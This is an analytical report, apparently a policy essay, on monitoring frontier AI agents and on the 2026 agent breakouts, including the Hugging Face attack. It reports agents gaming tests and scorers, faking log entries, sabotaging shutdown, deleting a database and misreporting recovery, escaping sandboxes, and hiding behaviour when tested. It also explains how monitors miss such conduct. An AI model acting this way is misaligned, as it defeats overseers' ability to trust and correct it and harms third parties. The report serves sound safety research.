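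Safety tests can also become too easy. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file to redirect an agent. At that rate, if attempts were independent, at least one in a series of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The security company Gray Swan used different attacks and estimated a success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts. That was much better than Sol's 27.0%, but a buyer who saw only the 99.79% figure would think the problem was almost solved.

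A test may also be too short for the model, as METR (2026) found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Sol sometimes extracted hidden tests or answers to solve a task, and the estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
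|---|---:|---:|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may hide an ability the model would have shown if it had followed the rules, while counting it as success may overstate the model's skill. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time human work.

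### Combining imperfect evidence

Assessors can reply that no single test has to settle the question. Engineers in other industries use a safety case, an argument that divides a claim such as "this plant is safe to operate" into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. An AI developer might argue that a model lacks certain abilities, that it showed no harmful tendencies in realistic tests, and that monitoring would catch it if both of those claims were wrong.

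METR reasoned similarly about Sol. Because it couldn't rely on its own measurement, it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. These conclusions are reasonable but depend on the developer's figures and on progress staying close to the trend. The second assumption is most likely to fail when capabilities advance suddenly, which is also when a warning would be most valuable.

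METR made the assumptions more explicit in its assessment of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous. It argued that this model was a small improvement because nothing critical had changed in its design, its training incentives or what it could access. An outsider can check each step of an argument like this and knows which changes would invalidate it.

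Combining sources of evidence helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that each of three tests misses a dangerous model 30% of the time but always passes a safe one. If the tests fail independently, all three miss a dangerous model 2.7% of the time, and three clean results reduce the chance of danger to about 0.3%. If the tests always fail together because the model recognises them, three clean results provide no more evidence than one, and the chance of danger is still about 3.2%.

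A safety argument depends on the assumptions that no common cause, such as the model's awareness that it is being tested, undermines all the evidence at once, that the list of ways the model could cause harm is complete, and that the model in use has the same tools, permissions and safeguards as the one tested. Li and colleagues recommend publishing test-awareness scores next to safety results, so that readers can at least judge how much to discount the results.

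The strongest safety arguments so far have relied on models being unable to cause serious harm, and METR concentrated on capability in its assessment of Sol. METR expects models' tendencies to matter more as models improve. They already matter more in cybersecurity, where OpenAI says that Astra has reached the "Critical" level, so the argument for Astra's safety has to depend more on safeguards and good behaviour. Clean tests are weaker evidence of good behaviour than of inability, even though it is difficult to get a model to show everything it can do.

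METR even found some reassurance in Sol's misconduct. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected this and told METR about it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR would become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says that the review covered confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat its assessment as formal oversight.)

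Astra came out ten weeks later. In OpenAI's tests it misbehaved much less than Sol, but in the replayed staff tasks it mentioned being tested more than three times as often. Better training or a better ability to recognise tests could explain the improvement. According to METR, outsiders can't tell from pre-release tests whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

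## How are systems watched while they run?

A model that passes its tests because it recognises them may behave differently in real use, and live monitoring can reveal this. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, argues that models are now capable enough for their ordinary use to provide evidence of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the people in charge don't share. It calls for monitoring models both inside the companies that develop them and among customers.

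Developers can see far more of what their models do than anyone else can, because their models run on computers they own or rent. Outsiders have to rely on whatever evidence becomes public.

### What developers record

A coding agent's session can leave several kinds of record. The prompt shows what the user asked for, and the chain of thought shows what the model wrote before acting. Tool calls list each command, search and file edit, along with its result. Network logs show which outside computers the session contacted, and the operating system can keep its own list of the files opened and programs started.

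The finished work may reveal none of this. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent had to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. The agent succeeded almost unaided, for about $1,000. But it invented a phone number instead of asking its operators for the real one, and nobody noticed until researchers read the logs afterwards.

An agent's own account is also a poor substitute for a log. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the operator that nobody could undo the deletion, which delayed the recovery. Bollinger and colleagues say that records made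 by the core of the operating system are more trustworthy because they stay intact even if an agent tries to alter its own logs.

No staff could read all these records, so monitoring usually starts with automatic classifiers. A classifier that is cheap to run scores every session, and a more capable model reads the suspicious ones in context. The worst cases go to a person, who can examine the full record and call someone with the authority to stop the agent. Some classifiers check an action before it takes effect and can block it. Others check the session afterwards, which costs less to run and doesn't slow the user down, but the harm may already have happened by then.

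A monitor can't detect danger in sessions it doesn't cover. If it covers 80% of sessions and catches 99% of the dangerous ones among them, it catches about 79% of all dangerous sessions, or less if the uncovered sessions are riskier than average. Internal deployment may well be riskier, because staff use the newest models first and sometimes with fewer safeguards. They also use models as research assistants and to produce training data, so a fault in one model could affect its successor.

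A model keeps changing during training, so a clean record from last week comes from a slightly different system. An agent that practises using tools during training can also do damage if its environment is unintentionally connected to the internet. Evaluations need live monitoring for the same reason, as AISI learned in July 2026.

Developers can't see all public use either. Bollinger and colleagues point out that some developers let business customers switch off logging of inputs and outputs. When an agent works on a customer's machine, the screenshots, keystrokes and files stay there, and the developer may see only the requests the agent sends to the model.

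OpenAI's replay of old staff tasks illustrates what a developer can learn from its records. But the tools were simulated, so the replay doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would have caught the same behaviour live. METR's assessment of Sol offers some evidence of this, since OpenAI had itself detected the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour.

Anthropic has focused partly on checking actions before they are taken. In 2026 it made automatic checks the default in its coding agent, replacing human approval of each step. Its figures on inattentive human reviewers are a good reason for the change, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions the automatic check misses. Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with an operator's ability to direct, modify or shut them down, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The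 extension commits the company to managing this risk, but doesn't include how many sessions it watches or what it has found.

Verma argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (December 2026) that AI companies had moved quickly to lock down their systems after that summer's breakouts, but that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with the systems' capabilities. Better containment limits the damage an agent can do, but a company that can't monitor its agents well won't know when containment has failed.

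### Why readable reasoning helps

The same action can have an innocent or a worrying explanation, and the chain of thought can help a monitor tell them apart. In AISI's September 2026 simulation, a log of GPT-6 Astra's actions alone would show it asking for permission, receiving an answer and attacking, which looks like a misunderstanding. Only its chain of thought showed that it had sometimes suspected the answer was automatic.

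The model's reasoning also comes before its actions. If it writes that it plans to delete a backup, a fast monitor can stop it before it does.

The reasoning may be incomplete, however, as AISI found with models that cheated. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Some models later claimed to have complied, even while describing how they had prevented the shutdown. Innocent reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that there is no problem, though incriminating reasoning is strong evidence of one.

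Monitorability is how well an observer can use a model's reasoning to work out what the model is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. The company had no commercial reason to exaggerate this, so the statement is fairly credible. If the monitor in the replay relied partly on the models' reasoning, it may have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's, so for the two models to have misbehaved equally, it would have to have been only 47% as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's. That would be a large difference in detection, and OpenAI could test for it by staging misbehaviour by both models and publishing how much of it the monitor caught.

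Developers can also make the chain of thought less reliable as evidence during training. If they penalise a model whenever its reasoning looks bad, it may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a related 2024 experiment on models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. Safety training sometimes taught these models to recognise tests and hide the unsafe behaviour more effectively. The experiment concerned behaviour rather than penalties on reasoning, but it shows that training can hide a problem without fixing it. A developer that wants to monitor the chain of thought therefore has a reason not to train the model on how its reasoning looks.

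### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a developer runs 10 million sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 99% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, and the monitor is a very good one. On an average day it raises

10 × 0.99 ≈ 9.9 true alarms

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

About one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the reviews take about 830 hours a day, more than 100 people's full-time work.

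The monitor fails in this way because dangerous sessions are so rare. Raising its catch rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alarm every ten days and leave the false alarms unchanged. Reducing the false alarms helps much more:

| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 830 hours |
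| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 84 hours |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 in 11 | 9 hours |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 1 in 2 | 1.7 hours |

The table assumes that the monitor still catches 99% of dangerous sessions, but making a classifier harder to trigger usually makes it miss more of them.

A second monitor can help by screening the first one's alarms. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, reviewers are left with about 100 false alarms and nine real ones. But this works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. Both can mistake a security engineer's legitimate work for an attack, for example, and then the second monitor dismisses far fewer false alarms.

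The developer could also limit monitoring to the sessions in which an agent could do the most harm. Suppose that 1% of sessions give an agent access to model weights or other critical systems, and that these include nine of the ten dangerous sessions. On these 100,000 sessions, the original monitor would produce about 100 false alarms and nine true ones. The tenth would go unmonitored, so this approach requires the developer to know which permissions are dangerous.

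Human reviewers make mistakes too, especially when nearly everything they see is harmless. Testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. If reviewers recognised real alarms at that rate, they would find one or two of the ten dangerous sessions each day. Trained security staff should do better, but they would have to stay alert through about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

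Developers need to search broadly for unusual behaviour, despite the false alarms, because nobody knows in advance what a dangerous agent will do. Such behaviour is hard to detect automatically. A security engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said of years of attempts to do so for servers and browsers that "we never really succeeded at that". The engineer had found that lists of known attack patterns, written by people, worked better. These lists can catch a repeat of an earlier incident but may miss a new kind.

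### Two threats seen from outside

Outside monitors can't read developers' logs, but they may be able to detect a system's effects. Bollinger and colleagues examined this possibility in June 2026 through a literature review and 14 expert interviews. They borrowed methods from open-source intelligence, which uses publicly available information, and from cybersecurity, where analysts profile attackers by their abilities, infrastructure and victims.

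In the first of two threat models, an agent escapes its developer's control and gathers computing power, money or other resources. The hypothetical agent works inside an AI company and acts to avoid being modified. By the time researchers notice that it is using too much computing power, several copies are running elsewhere.

In the second, an institution gives an agent legitimate access to important systems, and the agent gradually goes beyond its intended role. Their example is a defence ministry's logistics agent that reroutes supplies and makes purchases its commanders wouldn't have chosen. Its explanations satisfy its overseers. After six months the ministry can't easily override it without disrupting operations, and the shortages it has caused become apparent only in combat.

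The second threat, from an agent working inside an institution, is more immediate because current systems already have the abilities it requires. The first, from an escaped agent, requires abilities that systems had not fully demonstrated when the paper appeared. But the second is harder for outsiders to detect. An escaped agent has to obtain resources, which may leave traces outside the company, while an agent inside an institution already has permission to use everything it needs. An outsider might notice that a ministry's contracts were going to fewer suppliers, but would need internal records to tell whether the agent or a minister was responsible.

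Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that outside monitors could look for, and rate how feasible each is to observe and how useful it would be:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' published transcripts of AI systems defying or manipulating people | High | High |
| Work far beyond what a task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run frontier models | Medium | High |
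| Plausible explanations that hide how much a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other computers | Low; high with regulatory access | High |
| Budgets, purchases and official filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked access keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
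| Weak security at a supplier, found before its agent goes into use | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up infrastructure, such as favourite domain names | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions, such as acting independently or replaying training data | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on measured success rates. Some of the traces show only that AI was involved. One interviewee suggested looking for odd habits such as misplaced emojis in automated system checks, which might identify an agent's work but wouldn't show that the agent was out of control. Another thought it futile to distinguish agents from people by their technical traces, since both increasingly use the same devices and websites. This interviewee recommended looking for harmful activity whether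 a person or an agent is behind it, as security teams already do.

### The providers of computing power

Bollinger and colleagues emphasise traffic to the companies that run frontier models more than any other trace. Running a trained model to produce answers, called inference, takes a lot of hardware. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, said that a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to 16 specialised chips, and some designs need 72 or more. An agent's program can run on a laptop, but it must usually send a request to one of a few large providers each time it needs a frontier model to reason.

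The paper concludes that these providers are best placed to detect an escaped agent, because the agent will always need the hardware. The argument is sound for any agent that depends on a commercial frontier model. It also applies when the agent never steals its own weights, since access to someone else's model may be enough.

However, the claim that this is the "single most reliable" method available comes from the same cybersecurity director, and the paper rates its feasibility as only medium. Millions of legitimate programs contact the same providers. An outside observer can see that a computer is making connections, and how often, but encryption hides the content, so only unusual timing or scale would stand out. The paper also estimates that a very active agent would cost about $75 a day to run, so its spending may not be noticeable among that of a provider's business customers.

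The provider is much better placed, because it knows which account sent a request and may keep the content. The best point of detection is therefore also privately controlled, and outsiders can use it fully only if providers share information or the law requires them to. One interviewee considered voluntary sharing of safety data "deeply unlikely".

Where an agent runs largely determines who can watch it. If a company hosts its own agent in the cloud, the company and the model provider hold detailed logs, but outsiders usually see nothing unless something leaks. If a software supplier provides the same agent to hundreds of customers, each customer sees only its own use of the agent, and only the supplier can notice patterns across customers. If the agent runs on a local machine and the model runs elsewhere, the traffic between them is at least visible on the network.

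A fully local system, where the model also runs on the user's own computers, leaves almost no outside traces. No provider sees its requests or bills for them, and the only sign may be a complaint from someone the agent dealt with. Several interviewees were not very worried about such systems, and one described models that run on hardware costing under $5,000 as "really not that smart". But a well-funded user can buy or rent much better hardware, and AISI estimates that models with published weights are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Monitoring the large providers therefore gives limited protection against someone who runs such a model privately.

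### Counting incidents from public posts

The most developed outside method uses reports from users. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the observatory searches the social network X for evidence that AI systems have deceived users or acted against their wishes.

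The researchers first collected posts that mentioned AI together with a suspicious behaviour or a shocked reaction, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It was instructed to choose the lower score when uncertain.

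Only 895 reports scored 5 or more. After merging reports of the same event and excluding experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents. About three-quarters of these (516) scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A score of 5 means that the evidence was clear enough to make an ordinary explanation less likely, but was incomplete, concerned something minor or raised some doubts about credibility.

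In the highest-scoring incident, an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a software library with about 130 million downloads a month. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which hadn't explicitly called for such an attack. The agent's behaviour was manipulative and took several steps, but it was far from catastrophic, and the researchers found no incidents that were catastrophic.

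Shaffer Shane and colleagues include behaviour that is only related to scheming, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction can count. Press reports often call the incidents "loss of control", but most don't fit the stricter meaning of the term. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that an Australian gym member's agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class to get its user a place. It later apologised but couldn't restore the other person's position. This misconduct shows that an agent may harm a third party to complete a task, but the user could still have switched the agent off.

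The columnist Satyen Bordoloi calls the Observatory's report alarmist and says it relies on language where it should rely on data, though he accepts that the findings contain some truth. He is right that "scheming" suggests more intention than a screenshot can prove. But the systems still deleted files and made false statements, whatever word is used to describe this, and the scoring at least separates minor incidents from more serious ones.

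The scoring has a false-alarm problem too. The researchers tested it on 52 selected posts that two experts also scored. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70 and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77. That is good for a matter of judgement, but 52 posts are too few to detect a low error rate. If Claude wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to just 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 reports, or around 40%, would be false.

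The posts may also mislead. Users can fake screenshots, leave out the prompt that caused the behaviour, or mistake an ordinary bug for deception. The Observatory instructs its scoring model to mark down such cases but doesn't contact every user. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. A single report may be wrong, but a sudden cluster gives investigators reason to look closer.

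The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and general complaints about AI 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI doesn't fully explain the increase. But the Observatory doesn't know how many agent sessions took place. If use of agents grew fivefold over the same months, the rate of incidents per session might not have changed. People would still have suffered more incidents, but the figures wouldn't show that models were becoming less trustworthy.

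The count rose again in July 2026, when the Observatory recorded 306 incidents, compared with 158 in June. That brought the year's total to 1,664, according to the Chinese-language report IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). News about misbehaving agents may have made users more willing to post that summer, so a single month's jump may overstate the rise in incidents. The total is still probably far below the real number, and successful deception is the least likely to be counted. Eastern Eye notes that most of the reports came from software developers, and that the Observatory can count an incident only if someone notices it, recognises its importance and posts about it on X.

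Despite these faults, the method covers many companies' products without their permission, and it can be faster than most alternatives. Existing incident databases depend heavily on news stories, which favour dramatic events. For example, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) records the whole July increase, more than 300 incidents, as one entry based on a news article. Official reports can also be slow, since the EU's AI Act allows two to 15 days to report serious incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think public posts could give a signal within minutes, though only after a user has noticed something wrong.

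### Indications and warnings

A government can't judge how worried to be from a collection of incidents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose adapting a method that US intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts first choose indicators, which are signs that would suggest an attack is coming, such as a build-up of military equipment. They then watch for indications, which are evidence that those signs have appeared.

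The seven indicators chosen for loss of control are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation means that a system competently pursues the wrong goal because that goal gave the right results in training. In one experiment, an agent seemed to have learned to collect a coin at the end of a game level. When researchers put the coin in the middle, the agent ignored it and still went to the end.

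The indications feed into a warning scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has observed any. At level 1, they appear only in research. Level 2 adds isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 requires consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down, corrective measures don't work and harm is large-scale.

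A shared scale could help technical staff and ministers understand each other, but the levels are hard to apply. The criteria for level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in the agent that deleted the database and faked the records, an incident that also involved concealment and harm. If those criteria are enough, one quickly contained incident at one company in 2025 put the world at level 4, the second-highest. If level 4 also requires widespread incidents, someone has to decide how many incidents count as widespread. The paper takes no position on the current level and leaves detailed countermeasures to later publications.

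It also acknowledges that a loss of control might happen in a way that the indicators don't cover, that dangerous systems might already be widely used by the time the warning reached level 4, and that AI systems might act faster than people could respond. The scale is therefore better suited to tracking gradual change over months than to warning of an agent that escapes overnight.

### Privacy and the lack of a real test

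More monitoring exposes more people's private activity. Users give AI systems medical questions, business plans and unpublished code. In the earlier example, human reviewers would read about 10,000 harmless sessions a day, or more than 3.6 million a year, so reducing false alarms protects privacy as well as saving time. A developer can also have software screen sessions first, show reviewers only the part that raised the alarm, record who opened it and delete harmless cases quickly. However, a reviewer who sees only one command may not understand what the agent was doing, and an investigator may later need a session that the developer has deleted.

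Internal deployment raises fewer of these problems, since the company owns the work and can tell its staff that it keeps records. The newest models also run there first, so it is a sensible place for the most thorough monitoring.

Outside monitoring also raises privacy problems. The Observatory uses posts that people chose to publish and removes usernames before analysis, but a screenshot may still contain information about someone who never agreed to share it. Monitoring traffic to AI providers would be much more intrusive. Even without reading the content, an observer could learn which organisations and people used AI, when and how much. A government could use the same system to watch journalists or political opponents. Having providers search their own records for a specific danger and pass on only suspicious cases would expose far fewer people than general collection of network traffic.

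Outside monitoring is also unproven as a way to detect an escaped agent. Bollinger and colleagues completed their study in 12 weeks, and they call their frameworks exploratory because in June 2026 they had no confirmed loss of control to test them against. The Observatory has shown that it can find misbehaviour that users noticed and published, which is a different task from finding an agent that has escaped without its operators knowing.

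A drill could provide some evidence. With the providers' consent, researchers could run a harmless agent that rents computing power and copies a dummy file, while outside monitors who didn't know the time or place tried to find it. If they failed, the method would need more work or better access to data. Success would show that they could find an agent that wasn't trying to hide.

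## How were the breakouts of 2026 discovered?

In 2026, AI agents got into the computers of real organisations. In the best-documented cases, this happened while the agents' developers were testing them. Each incident has a date when the agents acted and a later date when someone noticed, so the incidents offer some evidence of how well monitoring works in practice, although nobody planned them as tests of it.

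### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation from the internet and each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

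The dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to gain administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They took more credentials and four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account in which the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with tests of this kind.

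Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to an AI tool that sorts the company's security records and connected several separate signals. The company shut the agents out on 13 July. The link blogger skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later estimate that the agents had been inside for roughly two and a half days.

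Hugging Face then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it had to run a model with published weights on its own computers. On 16 July, it told the public about the attack and said that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The company knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model it was or whose.

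The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own research systems, which agents were by then attacking. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. The two companies realised they were investigating the same attack, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

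OpenAI's alarm therefore detected a later attack on OpenAI, not the one on Hugging Face, and evidence from Hugging Face linked the two. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, that alarm would not have sounded. Hugging Face might still have traced them, because its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

The attack also ended partly by chance. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them, but doesn't know why. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

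### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a request on an internal service where other agents might see it. Other agents found the note and added their own, creating an unofficial message board. By 26 May, agents had used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

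On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The responders correctly linked it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board and a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A second alarm followed on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed the service. This time, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand why the message board mattered, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

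Of the six steps from a sign to an effective action, the first two worked. The signs appeared and the tools recorded them. The process failed at the decision step in June, and the repair failed in July. The alarm of 27 June came within about a day of the agents gaining administrator rights. OpenAI then took 23 days to shut the test down completely, so counting only the time to detection would make the response look like a success.

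OpenAI claims its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Before July, it had used such monitoring mainly on staff coding work and much less on research tests. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for, and an alert doesn't guarantee that staff will stop a test, since they let one continue after the June alarm.

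### What the agents were trying to do

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board during the attack on Hugging Face and in the days before it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

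This board began with one agent whose task was impossible because the flaw it had to exploit could not produce the required result. The agent asked for ideas on the board, and 53 agents posted nearly 1,200 messages within three hours. Another agent with the same task later became a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

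The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to generate the answers, but they expected the scorer to also check the record of their work and reject an answer obtained improperly. They therefore looked for ways to make a false result look genuine.

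METR's software examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these classifications in detail and warns that the motives were often hard to separate. The distinction matters for monitoring because an agent that learns to deceive the scorer could make more results unreliable than one that copies the answer to a single test.

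The check that the agents expected did not exist, and they could have passed by submitting their answers. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked an outside company partly because they overestimated how closely OpenAI was checking them.

Some agents also tampered with the evidence. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the records, all of them obvious, small-scale trials. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors used different logs from those METR received. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about deceiving people. A search of all the records found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

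METR's findings have limits. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. OpenAI set the dates under review and could remove confidential details, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report notes this. METR did not examine how OpenAI had detected and investigated the attack, so the dates of the missed alarms rest on OpenAI's word, although the company had little reason to invent evidence against itself.

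### Breaches found months later

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found that the models had broken into the live systems of three organisations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). They had been doing practice hacking exercises run with Irregular, a security-testing company. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet.

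SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that only six runs were involved, four of which affected the same organisation. This was about one run in 23,500, too rare for a random sample to find reliably, so Anthropic needed to search every run. The earliest incidents dated from April, and The State of AI reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

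Other cases became known in September. After a newspaper's report, Google's Gemini models were confirmed to have been involved in breaches in May. On 10 September, the Australian government learned of a June incident involving its Medicare portal. OpenAI had known about the incident since August. Transluce, an AI research organisation, published an analysis of attempts on a Canadian government site but said it was unsure who or what was behind them, so the table leaves that case out.

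| Case | Date of action | Discovery | Who was told, and when | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, detected by the victim | 11–13 July | By 13 July, through Hugging Face's AI-assisted alarm | Public, 16 July | At most about 2.5 days |
| Hugging Face, detected by the developer | 11–13 July | 20 July, when OpenAI followed up an alarm about other activity | Hugging Face, 20 July; public, 21 July | About 9 days |
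| Three organisations breached by Claude models | From April | 21–30 July, through Anthropic's review of old runs | Public, 30 July | 82 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Gemini breaches | May | Reported by a newspaper before confirmation in September | Public, by September | Up to about 4 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August, by OpenAI | Australian government, 10 September | 1 to 3 months |

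The ranges reflect uncertainty about the exact dates. For the Gemini breaches, the figure is an upper limit, since someone may have known before the newspaper did. For Medicare, the government found out 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did. The detection lag doesn't include such a delay, but an affected organisation can't change its passwords or look for damage until the delay ends.

The attack on Hugging Face also affected other organisations. From 9 July, agents stored files in an exposed account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. The same day, they broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a staging post. Modal says the break-in did not compromise its own platform. Hugging Face contacted Modal about the application on 13 July, but OpenAI traced the storage account only after the alarm of 19 July.

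### Which routes worked

Live alarms led to the fastest discoveries. Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents within two and a half days, and AISI took up to three days to notice its own agents' actions later that month. Even these delays are long for an attack by agents. OpenAI's agents took under 13 hours to go from running their first command on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. If nobody answers an alarm until after the weekend, the response can limit such an attack but not prevent it. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alarm reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

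Searching old logs was much slower, but it found what alarms had missed. Anthropic's delay arose because nobody had searched the records for this purpose, although they existed from the day of each run. A company that ran the same search every night could have found the April breaches within a day, if someone had already thought to look for them.

Victims are an unreliable source of warnings. Hugging Face had good detection tools and uncovered an attack that OpenAI had missed, while two of the organisations that Claude entered never noticed the intrusion. Journalists can reveal what a company has not announced, but the Gemini case became public months after the event, too late for a report to help contain it.

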